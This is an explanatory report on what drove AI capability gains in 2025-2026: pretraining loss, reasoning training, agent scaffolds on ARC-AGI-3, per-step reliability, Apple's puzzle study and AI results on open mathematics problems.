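*gw's Shortform* (gw, 2026), a comment on the forum LessWrong, accepts the figures but argues that the fall in 2026 is mostly delayed work. OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for about two years. Then a model with the internal name Spud arrived around March 2026, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, described it as two years of research coming to fruition together. Five or six months passed between Spud and the base of GPT-6.2 Astra, enough time for another very large training run. gw thinks METR should have treated this as the default explanation.

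If gw is right, the long-run average is a better guide to OpenAI's pace than either of METR's two slopes. OpenAI's loss fell by 0.15 in the roughly three and a half years after GPT-4, or about 0.04 a year, which is twice METR's earlier rate and about a quarter of its later one. The Anthropic curve fits this explanation fairly well, because Anthropic's loss kept falling before 2026 while OpenAI's was nearly flat. METR's researchers think this may account for part of the difference in how sharply the two curves bend. But a delay would change when the improvement happened, not how large it was. By late 2026 OpenAI's base models were much better than GPT-4, and almost all of that improvement had come within a year.

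### Equal loss, unequal ability

Anthropic's record runs from Claude 1, released in 2023, to three unreleased models from August, September and November 2026. *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* (Faisal, 2026) explains that the two companies' losses can't be compared directly because each uses its own code, but the shapes of their curves can.

Better base models don't have to be enormous. Sam McCandlish of Anthropic wrote that most Claude models released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, each took less than 10^26 arithmetic operations to train, and often far less. 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026) reported his remark and noted that it surprised many people in the field, who had assumed the training runs were much larger.

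Kaplan also compared loss with ability, which he measured using AECI, Anthropic's internal version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. The index combines results from many benchmarks into one score. The table gives his figures as they appear in oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026).

| Model | Pretraining loss | AECI |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | about 0.902 | 149 |
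| GPT-4.5 | about 0.876 | 137 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | nearly the same for all three Claude models | 130 |
| Claude 3.6 Sonnet | | 133 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | | 140 |

o3 scored 22 points higher than GPT-4o, although their base models predict code almost equally well. GPT-4.5 had a clearly better base than either, but it scored 12 points below o3 and only 10 above GPT-4o. Even that 10-point lead may not be due to the base alone, since OpenAI trained GPT-4.5 further after pretraining too. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, attributes much of the gap between GPT-4o and o3 to reinforcement learning, as Kaplan does.

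This is the best public evidence that the leading companies made large gains without a better base model, and it comes from systems far bigger than those in the academic experiments. But equal loss doesn't prove that two models share a base. GPT-4o is the likely starting point for o1, but o3 may have started from GPT-4.1, a later model. A new base could also be better at mathematics or science without being any better at predicting OpenAI's code.

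Reinforcement learning also can't be credited with all the gains, because o1 and o3 write far more before they answer than GPT-4o does. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* makes the same point about the whole period, because heavier reinforcement learning, more inference compute and written reasoning all arrived within a few months of one another. A fairer comparison would give GPT-4o as many tokens as o3, spread over repeated attempts. Voting over 64 attempts raised GPT-4o's AIME score only slightly, so extra attempts probably wouldn't have closed a gap of this size.

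The table shows that o3 does much more than GPT-4o with a base model of about the same quality. It doesn't show whether training gave o3 new abilities or made it more reliable at problems its base model could already solve, perhaps once in a thousand attempts. Finding out would require sampling that base model, which OpenAI has not released.

### Reasoning training measured in compute

Another way to size these gains is to ask how much extra pretraining would have had the same effect. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks trends in AI, estimated this in 2025 and called the result a compute-equivalent gain. Its researchers worked in three steps:

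1. Collect the benchmark scores and pretraining compute of several models in one family, such as OpenAI's GPT series, and fit an S-shaped curve that predicts the score from the compute.
2. Take a reasoning model's score and read off the curve how much pretraining compute an ordinary model would need to match it.
3. Divide that by the compute of the reasoning model's non-reasoning counterpart.

For example, suppose using ten times as much pretraining compute raises a model family's score on a test from 50% to 70%. If reasoning training produces the same improvement without changing the base model, its compute-equivalent gain is 10.

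Epoch AI estimated that o1's improvement over GPT-4o on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, was equivalent to using about 9 times as much training compute. The actual increase in training compute was probably under 20%. Epoch AI's estimates for two sets of competition maths problems were similar. For the step from Claude 3.5 Sonnet to Claude 3.7 Sonnet, its central estimate was around 10 times, with a range of 1 to 100. Epoch AI thinks a tenfold gain is plausibly larger, on these benchmarks, than the gain from the Transformer, the network design behind nearly all current language models.

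Claude 3.7 Sonnet can answer with or without extended thinking, so Epoch AI could roughly separate the effect of training from the effect of longer answers, and found that the two contributed about equally. Because these gains multiply, a tenfold total gain would mean a factor of about three from each. The longer answers were expensive because, even without extended thinking, Claude 3.7 Sonnet wrote two to three times as many tokens as its predecessor, and extended thinking multiplied that by another 10 to 20.

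Comparing GPT-4.5 with o1 gives a crude check on Epoch AI's estimate. GPT-4.5, which used roughly ten times the pretraining compute of GPT-4, beat GPT-4o by 10 points on Anthropic's index. o1 beat GPT-4o by 15.5 points. So on that index, reasoning training and longer answers together raised the score more than a roughly tenfold increase in pretraining compute did. This result matches or slightly exceeds the estimate if GPT-4o used about as much compute as GPT-4, but OpenAI hasn't disclosed how much it used.

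Epoch AI calls its estimates highly uncertain. It had only a few models to fit, and some of the benchmark questions may have been in their training data. The estimate for Claude assumes that version 3.7 is version 3.5 with reasoning training added, which Anthropic has never confirmed. The fitted curve also attributes all improvement within a model family to compute. Some of that improvement came from better pretraining methods, so the curve overstates the effect of compute, which probably makes the estimated gain from reasoning too low.

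The result also varies a lot by task. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet with its largest thinking budget, the gain was four times as large on competition maths as on GPQA. About a tenth of the benchmarks Epoch AI examined showed essentially no improvement from reasoning. Reasoning models did little better at guessing where a photograph was taken or at writing fiction. Scores on most of the other benchmarks rose by more than five percentage points. But benchmarks mostly consist of questions with checkable answers, which are the easiest for developers to use in reinforcement learning, so a figure of 9 or 10 probably overstates how much reasoning training helped with work in general.

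### Does later training only harness the base?

Pachocki can accept every number in Kaplan's table. He thinks of a base model as a compressor, because a program that predicts text well can also store it in less space. A file of code compresses to about 1.31 bits per token at a loss of 0.91, and to about 1.10 at a loss of 0.76. He thinks a model that compresses better has captured more of the structure behind the text, and reinforcement learning then puts that structure to use. Raschka similarly holds that pretraining gives the model knowledge, later training lets it access that knowledge, and the scaffold lets it apply it.

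Two further observations support Pachocki. First, OpenAI says that written reasoning does not reduce a model's perplexity, so thinking for longer doesn't seem to be a substitute for better pretraining, at least at predicting text. Second, OpenAI spent more than a year adding reinforcement learning to base models with a loss near 0.90, which produced large gains on benchmarks, but its models began solving important open problems in mathematics only when the base model's loss reached about 0.76. The timing is only suggestive, because OpenAI was also improving its reinforcement learning throughout 2026.

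A better base should make later training more productive, because GRPO can learn only from problems that the model sometimes solves, and a better base brings more problems within reach. Some of the resulting gain depends on both the better base and the reinforcement learning, so there is no single correct way to divide the credit between them.

Researchers could at least measure how strongly the effects of pretraining and reasoning training depend on each other if they had four models. Three are in Kaplan's table. GPT-4o has the older base and no reasoning training, o3 has a similar base and a lot of reasoning training, and GPT-4.5 has a better base but no reasoning training. The fourth would be GPT-4.5 with o3's reasoning training. If the gains from pretraining and reasoning training simply add up, it should score about 159, which is GPT-4o's 127 plus 10 for the better base and 22 for the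 reasoning training. A much higher score would support Pachocki's view. GPT-5.5 has a loss close to GPT-4.5's, but it is a poor substitute for the fourth model because OpenAI trained it a year after o3 with newer methods.

In a preliminary note, METR researchers Megan Kinniment, Manish Shetty and Brian Goodrich offer a hypothesis for why OpenAI's loss curve bends sharply in 2026 but neither the Epoch Capabilities Index nor METR's own index bends at that point. They suggest, according to Techkoll's summary, that models differ in how good the base is and in how well they use extra tokens when answering. Benchmarks usually don't limit how much a model writes, so a gain in either raises the score. On this account, OpenAI's models improved mainly in their use of tokens while the loss was flat, and after that, more of the improvement may have come from the base.

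### An estimate from open models

Only Ivanov has tried to put a number on the share. He took 19 open reasoning models released between January 2025 and July 2026, with between 8 billion and a trillion weights. For each he measured the base model's log-perplexity, adjusted so that different tokenizers wouldn't distort the comparison. He then fitted an equation of the form

ECI = a + b × (log-perplexity) + c × (release date).

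The coefficient c, the yearly gain among models whose bases predict text equally well, was 6.9 points (95% confidence interval 4.8 to 9.0). The best open models improved by 13.3 points a year over the same period, so about 52% of that pace (35% to 75%) remained after controlling for base quality. By this estimate, better base models account for roughly the other half.

The equation explains 90% of the variation in scores, and the result was about the same whether Ivanov measured perplexity on code, web text or other material. But 19 models is a small sample, and the release date stands in for everything that changed over those 18 months, including better reinforcement learning and longer answers. The companies with the best base models may also have had the best later training, in which case the equation overstates the base model's contribution. Ivanov isn't sure that the result applies to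 closed models. All 19 models were already reasoning models, so the estimate leaves out the initial jump from models like GPT-4o to models like o1, in which the base hardly changed.

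## What do agent scaffolds add?

Changing the scaffold can raise a benchmark score as much as using a new model can. Unlike pretraining and reinforcement learning, it does this without changing the model's weights.

### The agent loop

Suppose an agent has to fix an online shop that charges tax twice.

1. The scaffold assembles the model's input: the task, a description of the available tools, and a record of what has happened so far.
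2. The model writes some reasoning and then an action, such as a command to run the shop's tests.
3. The scaffold recognises the command, checks that the agent has permission to run it, and runs it.
4. The scaffold adds the result to the record, for example an error message that points to line 212 of a file.
5. If the record is getting too long for the model's context window, the amount of text it can take in at once, the scaffold shortens it.
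6. The loop returns to step 1. It ends when the model declares the bug fixed or the budget runs out.

Only step 2 always depends on the model. Most of the rest is ordinary software, and a basic version takes a few dozen lines of code. To manage memory, a scaffold can delete the oldest text, which doesn't require the model, or have the model write a summary, whose quality depends on the model.

The loop gives the model facts that its weights don't contain. For example, the model can run one command to read line 212 of a private file, which it couldn't learn from any amount of resampling. Without further training, an agent can therefore solve problems that the same model couldn't solve alone in any number of attempts.

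The design is older than reasoning models. In spring 2023, soon after GPT-4's release, programmers built Auto-GPT and BabyAGI, which had a model write a list of tasks, work through them and store the results for later. Auto-GPT could also search the web and edit files. These systems had most of the components of today's agents, but they often repeated steps or lost track of the goal, and they seldom finished long tasks. One cause was limited memory, since the standard GPT-4 could take in only 8,192 tokens at once.

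### One model under several scaffolds

ARC-AGI-3, a set of puzzle games that the ARC Prize Foundation launched in March 2026, provides unusually clear comparisons. The agent sees a 64×64 grid of coloured cells and a list of legal actions, but not the rules or the goal. Its score depends on how many actions it needs compared with people playing for the first time. A score of 100% means it finished every level of every game in no more actions than the human baseline. Trying every move until something works therefore earns a low score, but the agent can think for as long as it likes between moves.

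*ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored 70.3% with ARC Prize's standard scaffold and 100% with one adapted to OpenAI's models. The two scaffolds differ mainly in what they keep in memory.

OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) explains the effect using an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol. After each action, the standard scaffold discarded the model's private reasoning and kept only its moves and brief notes. It also deleted the oldest messages once the record passed 175,000 characters. One grid has 4,096 cells, so the record could hold at most about 42 grids, and a game can run to hundreds. OpenAI kept the reasoning and summarized old text instead of deleting it, a method called compaction. The score almost tripled, and the model wrote a sixth as many tokens.

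Zeng, Wang and colleagues got much further with the same model and a scaffold called Schema, which they describe in *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public*. Schema has the model write each game's rules as a program, test the program against everything that has happened so far, and plan its moves inside the program. The table shows GPT-5.6 Sol's scores on the public games.

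| Scaffold | Score |
|---|---|
| Standard | 13.3% |
| With retained reasoning and compaction | 38.3% |
| Schema | 95.4% |

OpenAI estimates that the average human tester would score 48% on these games.

Schema's score is inflated in two ways. Zeng and colleagues reran the model with more reasoning effort on any game where it scored below 80, and kept the higher score. The games are also public, so designers can adjust a scaffold to suit them. Neither is likely to explain most of the rise from 13% to 95%. A better reason for caution is that Schema gives some of the work to ordinary code, which can simulate a game without errors once the rules are right. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* makes the same point about a similar set-up, where the score measures the model and its tools together. The human testers had no code interpreter or scratch pad.

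These gains do not come from running a model more. GPT-6 Astra, the predecessor of GPT-6.2 Astra, scored 62.7% for $26,000 with the standard scaffold and 99.9% for $19,000 with the adapted one. When a scaffold discards reasoning, the model has to work out the game again at every move, which wastes computation in the same way as resampling.

The gain also depends on the model's reasoning setting. The adapted scaffold raised GPT-6 Astra's score by 36 points at the highest reasoning effort and by about 80 points at low effort, from 17.5% to 98.0%. With reasoning switched off, the model scored 35.2% on the standard scaffold, twice its score at low effort, possibly because a model without private reasoning has to reason in visible notes, which the standard scaffold keeps.

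### Several models under one scaffold

The standard scaffold also allows a comparison in the other direction. The table puts the models in order of release.

| Model | Standard scaffold | Adapted scaffold |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 0.4% | – |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.8% | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 49.8% | 97.5% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 81.2% | 97.7% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |

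The Claude figure in the last column comes from ARC Prize's *Results*, which doesn't label scaffolds, but the figure is too high to be the standard score.

OpenAI's models improved from 0.4% to 70.3% with the standard scaffold, so better scaffolds can't explain all of the progress. This assumes that ARC Prize didn't change its standard scaffold much during 2026. An adapted scaffold did lift GPT-6 Astra from 62.7% to 99.9%, as The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* reports, but the title overstates the scaffold's role. GPT-5.6 Sol scored only 38.3% with a similar scaffold, even on the public games, where it did better than on the hidden ones.

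The scaffold also accounts for part of the improvement. ARC Prize lists GPT-5.6 Sol at 7.8% and GPT-6 Astra, released less than two months later, at almost 100%. When both models use the standard scaffold, the difference is 55 points, and the adapted scaffold adds the other 37. But the split depends on which change is counted first. Suppose the adapted scaffold would have tripled GPT-5.6 Sol's score on the hidden games too, to about 23%. The scaffold would then have added 15 points to the old model, and the new model would have added the other 77. A good scaffold and a good model make each other more useful, much as a better base model makes reinforcement learning more productive.

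The choice of scaffold changes which model scores best. Claude Fable 5.2 beats GPT-6.2 Astra by 11 points on the standard scaffold but trails it slightly on adapted ones.

ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* used 160 replays and reasoning traces to look for the causes of the early failures. In one common failure, the model saw correctly what a move did but drew the wrong conclusion about how the game worked. That sounds like a weakness of the model, but OpenAI later blamed much of GPT-5.6 Sol's confusion on the scaffold. GPT-6 Astra's results suggest that both mattered. It scored 62.7% without retained reasoning, partly because it had become good at keeping notes, which a scaffold can otherwise do for it. Its notes were unusually dense and written in a shorthand of its own, such as "extend8 to3; retract10 to2".

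Scaffolds probably matter most in these games, because an agent that loses its notes loses almost everything it has learned. A coding agent can reread the project's files and rerun the tests, so discarding its reasoning should harm its performance less.

Outside controlled tests, companies often change the model and the scaffold together. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0, a test of ordinary computer work, at about 40 minutes per task, compared with 65.7% at about 75 minutes for GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI updated its Codex scaffold at the same time and reports that the model and scaffold together completed tasks on another test, Mind2Web, 1.9 times as fast as before. Customers can't tell how much of the difference they notice comes from the model.

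### Why small gains in reliability matter so much

If a task takes n steps, each step succeeds with probability p, and any error ruins the whole task, the chance of success is pⁿ. The number of steps at which the agent has even odds of finishing is

n = ln 0.5 / ln p ≈ 0.69 / (1 − p).

| Success rate per step | 10 steps | 100 steps | 500 steps | Steps for even odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 60% | 0.6% | almost 0% | 14 |
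| 99% | 90% | 37% | 0.7% | 69 |
| 99.9% | 99% | 90% | 61% | 693 |

Cutting an agent's error rate per step to a tenth lets it complete tasks ten times as long at the same success rate. METR's time horizon, the length of task that a model completes half the time, measures length in hours of human work instead of steps. Two models that get 99% and 99.9% of steps right look almost the same in a test of single steps. On 500-step tasks, the first nearly always fails and the second succeeds more often than not, which can look like a new ability, as in the earlier 20-step example.

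With 256 attempts at the 500-step task, the weaker model would still have about an 80% chance of succeeding at least once, but only if someone reset everything after each failure. A programmer can restore a folder of code, but can't undo an email the agent has sent to the wrong customer.

The simple formula is too pessimistic about agents that can correct themselves. If an agent notices and repairs a share r of its errors, the chance of a fatal error at each step falls to

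(1 − p)(1 − r).

An agent that gets 99% of steps right and repairs 90% of its errors has a fatal error rate of 0.1% per step. This gives it a 50% chance of finishing a task of 693 steps, compared with 69 steps if it made no repairs. An agent that gets only 95% of steps right but repairs 98% of its errors has the same fatal error rate. It would score lower on a test of single steps than an agent that gets 99% right and never repairs its errors, but it could finish tasks ten times as long. It would also cost more to run, because repairs take extra steps.

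Scaffolds contribute mostly through r. When a test fails, a coding agent can see that something is wrong, and Schema's programs make predictions that the next move can contradict. The model still has to act on these warnings. The reinforcement learning experiments on small models suggested that training may make a model more likely to do so, and that tendency would matter far more in an agent than in a single exam answer.

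In other respects the formula is too optimistic, because errors aren't independent. One false belief in an agent's notes can spoil every later step, as when GPT-5.5 or Opus 4.7 kept acting on a wrong theory of a game. Many tasks also depend on one hard step. ARC Prize noticed an almost all-or-nothing pattern in frontier models on ARC-AGI-3, where a model that understands how a game works usually plays it about as efficiently as a person. GPT-6 Astra, at its highest effort and with the adapted scaffold, used fewer actions than the median person on 96% of levels. The big improvement on this benchmark therefore seems to come more from better understanding of unfamiliar games than from fewer mistakes per move.

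### Training a model inside its scaffold

OpenAI says that it trains its models with retained reasoning and compaction, the same settings it uses in its products. So the adapted scaffold is close to the models' training conditions, rather than an optional addition to a finished model.

ARC Prize argues for its standard scaffold because a future general intelligence should manage with a minimal interface, and because a shared interface allows a fair comparison between companies. OpenAI replies that tests should match real use. ARC Prize now reports scores with both standard and adapted scaffolds. This seems right, but the standard scaffold is not entirely neutral, because it lowers some models' scores more than others. Moving from an adapted scaffold to the standard one lowers Claude Fable 5.2's score by about 16 points, GPT-6.2 Astra's by 30 and Gemini 4 Argon's by 48. Some of that difference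 may reflect how much each company's training relies on features that the standard scaffold lacks.

Reinforcement learning works much the same way for agents as for maths answers, except that each attempt is a whole session. The update normally leaves out the text that tools return, since the model didn't generate it.

Long sessions make the zero-reward problem worse. On a 50-step task, an agent with 90% reliability per step finishes 0.5% of the time, and a group of eight sessions contains a success only 4% of the time. At 95% reliability, the agent finishes 7.7% of the time, and 47% of groups contain a success. A modest improvement in the starting model can therefore make it possible to train on a task that previously gave almost no signal. This may be one reason reinforcement learning for long tasks came after the early GPT-4 agents, although developers had other reasons to wait, including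 cost.

*No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes a small-scale version of this overlap between scaffold and training. The paper's system runs the open model Qwen3.8-Flash-Next in OpenAI's Codex scaffold. While playing an ARC-AGI-3 game, each agent tests guesses about the rules with short batches of actions. It writes confirmed rules, rejected guesses and reusable scripts to files, which remain available when the context window fills up. The model's weights don't change during the test games, so all learning happens in the files and the context.

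Before the test, however, Frieder used recorded sessions from the same scaffold for further training. The recorder saved each exact token and the probability the model had given it. Reinforcement learning on old sessions typically needs those probabilities because the model has since changed. If the model gave an action a 20% probability then and gives it 30% now, the standard correction multiplies that action's weight in the update by 1.5.

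Frieder's best ARC-AGI-3 entry scored 75.6% on the competition's public leaderboard, using one graphics card for nine hours. GPT-6.2 Astra scored 70.3% on the standard scaffold, though the two may not have faced the same games. Frieder had to prune and compress the model heavily to make it fit, so a purpose-built scaffold seems able to offset large limits on the model's size. Frieder attributes the result to many complementary choices in design, training and efficient running, rather than to any single one.

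Over time, models may also take over what scaffolds used to do, so a gain first credited to a scaffold can later be credited to a model. In July 2026, Schema's designers had to build a process that made models write game rules as code. When ARC Prize gave GPT-6 Astra a place to run code, the model wrote board parsers, planners and search programs for each game. For one maze game with moving guards, it wrote programs for route-finding, combat and patrols, and used a fourth to check its predictions against what happened. The model designed these programs itself, though ARC Prize's scaffold may have encouraged it to write them.

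### Teams of agents

A team of agents is several loops running at once, usually all using the same model. If the agents work separately on the same task, the team is just resampling, and someone still has to pick the best result. It is harder to say when a cooperating team does better than one agent with the same total compute.

Dividing a task among several agents can save compute because each agent has a shorter record to process. In the simplest loop, the model reprocesses the whole record at every step. If each step adds L tokens, an agent that works for T steps processes about LT²/2 tokens in total. With 1,000 tokens per step and 400 steps, that is 80 million. Four agents that take 100 steps each process 5 million apiece, or 20 million together. The saving shrinks if the scaffold stores earlier computations for reuse, or if the agents need long explanations of one another's work. It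 disappears if each step depends on the one before, as in a long proof, because the work can't be divided.

Better memory can give a single agent a similar saving. Strands Agents, a software kit for building agents, uses a method called PRO-LONG, which keeps the full history in an external log and retrieves only the relevant parts. Its developers report that it used 4.2 to 5.8 times fewer billed tokens than Schema and another specialised scaffold, with similar ARC-AGI-3 scores.

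A second agent can also check the first one's work. An agent that is 99% reliable per step finishes a 200-step task 13% of the time. Doubling the compute to run a second independent attempt raises the chance of at least one success to 25%. If the extra compute instead runs a checker that reviews every step and catches 80% of errors in time to fix them, reliability per step rises to 99.8% and the chance of finishing rises to 67%. But one agent could use the same compute to check its own steps. A separate checker is useful only if it catches errors that the first agent would miss, and two copies of one model may well miss the same ones.

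Some of the best ARC systems use this kind of division. On ARC-AGI-2, a set of non-interactive puzzles, Frieder has several agents write and test programs independently, then a "refiner" inspects their solutions and revises the answers. In OPINE-World, an entry on ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI Community Leaderboard*, one agent plays the game while another rewrites a program that simulates it and searches for cases where the program is wrong. It scored 78.4% on the public games for $1,040. Another entry from the same month, which also keeps its planning in Python files, scored 19.8% for $115. OPINE-World cost nine times as much and had a different design, so its lead doesn't show how much the second agent helped. A fair test would give one agent the same model, tools and $1,040 budget. The design does address the problem of shared blind spots, though, because the simulation is checked against what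 happened in the game, not against what the agents believe.

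## What do new mathematical results and puzzle failures show?

Neither puzzle failures nor new mathematical results directly show whether an earlier model could have done as well with more attempts. People who doubt that reasoning models are a real advance often cite simple puzzles that the models fail once the puzzles get long enough. People who disagree cite famous open problems in mathematics that models solved in 2026.

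### Apple's puzzles

For *The Illusion of Thinking*, published in June 2025, Farajtabar and his colleagues at Apple chose four puzzles that they could make harder one step at a time:

- Tower of Hanoi. Move a stack of n disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, without ever putting a larger disk on a smaller one. The shortest solution takes 2^n − 1 moves.
- Checker Jumping. Swap n red and n blue checkers in a row that has one empty space. This takes (n + 1)² − 1 moves.
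- River Crossing. Take n actors and their n agents across a river in a small boat. No actor may be with someone else's agent unless their own agent is there too.
- Blocks World. Rearrange stacks of blocks into a given pattern.

"The Illusion of Thinking" compared Claude 3.7 Sonnet with and without extended thinking, and DeepSeek-R1 with DeepSeek-V3, its non-reasoning counterpart. Each model got 25 attempts at each puzzle size and could write up to 64,000 tokens per attempt. A simulator checked every move.

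On the smallest puzzles, the non-reasoning models matched or beat the reasoning models. The reasoning models led on medium-sized puzzles, and on large ones every model scored close to zero. Claude almost always solved the five-disk Tower of Hanoi, which takes 31 moves, but began to fail at around eight disks, which take 255. Near the point of failure, the reasoning models started to write less, although they had plenty of tokens left. Giving them the solution method in the prompt didn't help.

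The medium-sized puzzles are the most relevant to the "repeated runs" claim. The researchers gave the reasoning and non-reasoning models in each pair the same total number of tokens, so the non-reasoning model could make many short attempts, and counted a puzzle as solved if any attempt succeeded. The reasoning models still did better, so on these puzzles longer reasoning was a better use of tokens than resampling. Under the same rule, the two kinds of model did about equally well on the MATH500 benchmark, but the reasoning models were ahead on AIME 2024 and further ahead on AIME 2025.

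### Output limits and impossible puzzles

Lawsen (2025), in *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, replied within days, crediting an Anthropic model, Claude Opus, with most of the writing. His clearest objection is that River Crossing has no solution with six or more pairs and a boat that holds three people, so the Apple team had marked models wrong for not solving unsolvable puzzles. But this doesn't explain all of the failures, because Claude 3.7 Sonnet also failed the three-pair version, which can be solved in 11 moves.

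Lawsen also argued that the models stopped because their answers were getting too long. At about ten tokens per move, 64,000 tokens are enough for 12 disks but not for 13. He acknowledged that most models failed before nine disks, so they hadn't run out of space. He thinks they cut their answers short anyway, and quotes one that stopped "to avoid making this too long". When he asked several models for a program that would print the 15-disk solution, they nearly always wrote a correct one. But he ran only a few trials, and the program is a standard textbook exercise, so the models may have remembered it.

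*Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking* (Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues, 2025) tested the effect of answer length by asking Gemini 2.5 Pro for only a few moves at a time. Each request started from the position the model had reached. The model still struggled at around eight disks. Two copies taking turns did worse, and often moved disks back and forth without making progress.

When the researchers used only solvable versions of River Crossing, the results were very different. The model reliably got 100 pairs across with a boat that holds four. It did worst with five pairs and a boat that holds three, a version that takes far fewer trips but has far fewer valid solutions. The number of moves is therefore a poor measure of how hard a puzzle is.

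### Small errors that add up

A model's success rate can drop sharply as puzzles get longer, even if the way it works doesn't change. In the Tower of Hanoi, each extra disk roughly doubles the number of moves. If the model's reliability per move stays the same, each extra disk therefore roughly squares its chance of a perfect solution. A model that solves seven disks 90% of the time would solve eight about 81% of the time, nine 66%, ten 43%, eleven 19% and twelve 3%.

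Raju and Netrapalli (2026), in *A Model of Errors in Transformers*, found that independent errors like these don't fit the data well, and proposed a different formula. They assume that small errors in a model's attention to earlier text build up as the text gets longer. The model writes a wrong token when the total error passes a threshold. The formula for accuracy, a, depends on the length of the task, c, a noise rate, r, and the number of plausible ways to go wrong, q. When q = 2, it reduces to

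a = 1 − e^(−1/(rc²)).

With r = 0.0001, accuracy is near 100% for short tasks and then falls quickly, from 98% at 50 steps to 63% at 100, 22% at 200 and 6% at 400.

Raju and Netrapalli tested the formula on eight tasks with about 200,000 prompts, using two Gemini 2.5 models and DeepSeek-R1. For the Tower of Hanoi, they gave the model a rule that determined every move. Accuracy still fell as the number of moves grew, and followed the predicted curve. The formula failed completely for Gemini 2.5 Pro on ordinary addition, but worked once the prompt made the model use one fixed method. The researchers suspect that the model had been using different methods for numbers of different lengths.

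This would explain why the models the Apple team tested did no better when given the solution method, since they struggled to carry out the moves. It doesn't explain why they wrote less on harder puzzles. It also doesn't fully explain why Gemini 2.5 Pro failed when asked for only a few moves at a time, because shorter requests leave less text for errors to build up in. Even a good fit wouldn't prove that errors in attention are the cause.

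Even if accumulated errors fully explain the failures, they still matter. Tal Linzen, a researcher at New York University and Google, told Quanta Magazine that an AI system should be able to apply an algorithm reliably, whether or not people call that reasoning. But unreliability over hundreds of moves is weak evidence about whether reasoning training produced new abilities, because a model can learn to solve ten-move problems and still fail at those that take 255 moves.

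### How newer models do

*Empirical Evidence of Complexity-Induced Limits in Large Language Models* (Utsho, Ameen and colleagues, 2026) tested six models on nine puzzles, each at five or more levels of difficulty. The models included GPT-5 Pro, Gemini 3 Pro and the older Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The table shows some of the results.

| Puzzle | Result |
|---|---|
| Tower of Hanoi | Only Gemini 3 Pro and DeepSeek V3.2 passed level 4 |
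| Water jugs | Only Gemini 3 Pro passed level 4, and none passed level 5 |
| Logical constraints (SAT) | GPT-5 Pro passed up to level 6, while most others failed from level 3 |
| Rubik's Cube | Only DeepSeek V3.2 passed level 6 |
| Sudoku | Only GPT-5 Pro and Kimi K2 Thinking passed level 1, and none passed a higher level |

Stronger models got further than weaker ones, but none was best at everything. Any badly formatted answer counted as a failure, which may have contributed to the very poor Sudoku results.

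Utsho and colleagues treat a sudden drop in accuracy as a sign that a model is matching patterns, and say that accuracy should decline gradually if the model is genuinely reasoning. But they also estimate the chance of solving the Tower of Hanoi as p^(2^n − 1), where p is the chance of getting each step right and n is the number of disks. By that formula, any solver with a small, constant error rate would show a sudden drop, so the drop is consistent with both pattern matching and genuine reasoning.

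These models are well behind those of late 2026. Sébastien Bubeck of OpenAI told Quanta Magazine that models from GPT-5.5 onwards don't have the problem Apple found, but he didn't give test results. Subbarao Kambhampati, the computer scientist who thinks model reasoning is closer to recall, accepts that newer models can follow longer chains of steps, though unevenly. Agents can also avoid the problem by writing a program to solve the puzzle, as GPT-6 Astra did for the games in ARC-AGI-3.

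### A geometry problem from 1946

In 1946, Paul Erdős asked how many pairs among n points on a plane can be exactly one unit apart. In a square grid, the number of these pairs grows slightly faster than n, and most mathematicians believed that no other arrangement could do much better. In May 2026, OpenAI announced that one of its unreleased models had disproved this. The model found arrangements with about n^(1+ε) pairs, where ε is a fixed positive number. For a grid, the equivalent of ε shrinks towards zero as n grows.

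OpenAI described the system as a general-purpose reasoning model. Bubeck said it didn't use the proof checker Lean. Outside mathematicians checked the proof and wrote a companion paper to explain it. The Princeton number theorist Will Sawin soon improved the result by showing that ε can be larger than 0.014.

It isn't clear how many attempts the model needed. Quanta Magazine reported that it solved the problem "in one shot", but Natural20, a newsletter, noted that OpenAI hadn't disclosed the prompts, the number of attempts, the computing cost or the model's name. "One shot" may mean only that a single response contained the whole proof, in which case OpenAI could have sampled many others. The company released a rewritten summary of the model's reasoning, not the original text.

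Mathematicians disagree about how original the proof is. Ars Technica's *An OpenAI model solved a famous math problem* (2026) quotes Fields Medalist Tim Gowers calling it a milestone in AI mathematics. A column from the Mathematical Association of America is more reserved. It credits the model with assuming that Erdős was wrong and then persistently applying known approaches until one worked, though it adds that a graduate student who had done the same would now be a celebrity. Persistently applying known approaches sounds like sharpening, but a lot of good mathematics consists of using known tools in an unexpected place.

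### Two attempts at the Riemann hypothesis

The Riemann hypothesis, proposed in 1859, states that all the important zeros of a function closely connected to the prime numbers lie on one line. In August 2026, Anthropic reported that it had asked a research version of Claude to prove the hypothesis. Claude failed, but it improved a known result about the share of zeros on the line.

The published materials describe two sessions in Claude Code, Anthropic's programming scaffold, which together produced about 31 million tokens. In the first session, all 650 of the model's ideas failed. In the second, it coordinated about 60 subagents, ran 2,400 commands and downloaded 54 research papers. The result was a paper of about 35 pages and a version in Lean. Two Anthropic mathematicians, Levent Alpöge and Ralph Furman, examined the work, and a colleague helped Claude produce the Lean version. Scientific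 American's *No, Anthropic’s AI didn’t just solve math’s hardest problem* reported that the hypothesis itself was no closer to a proof.

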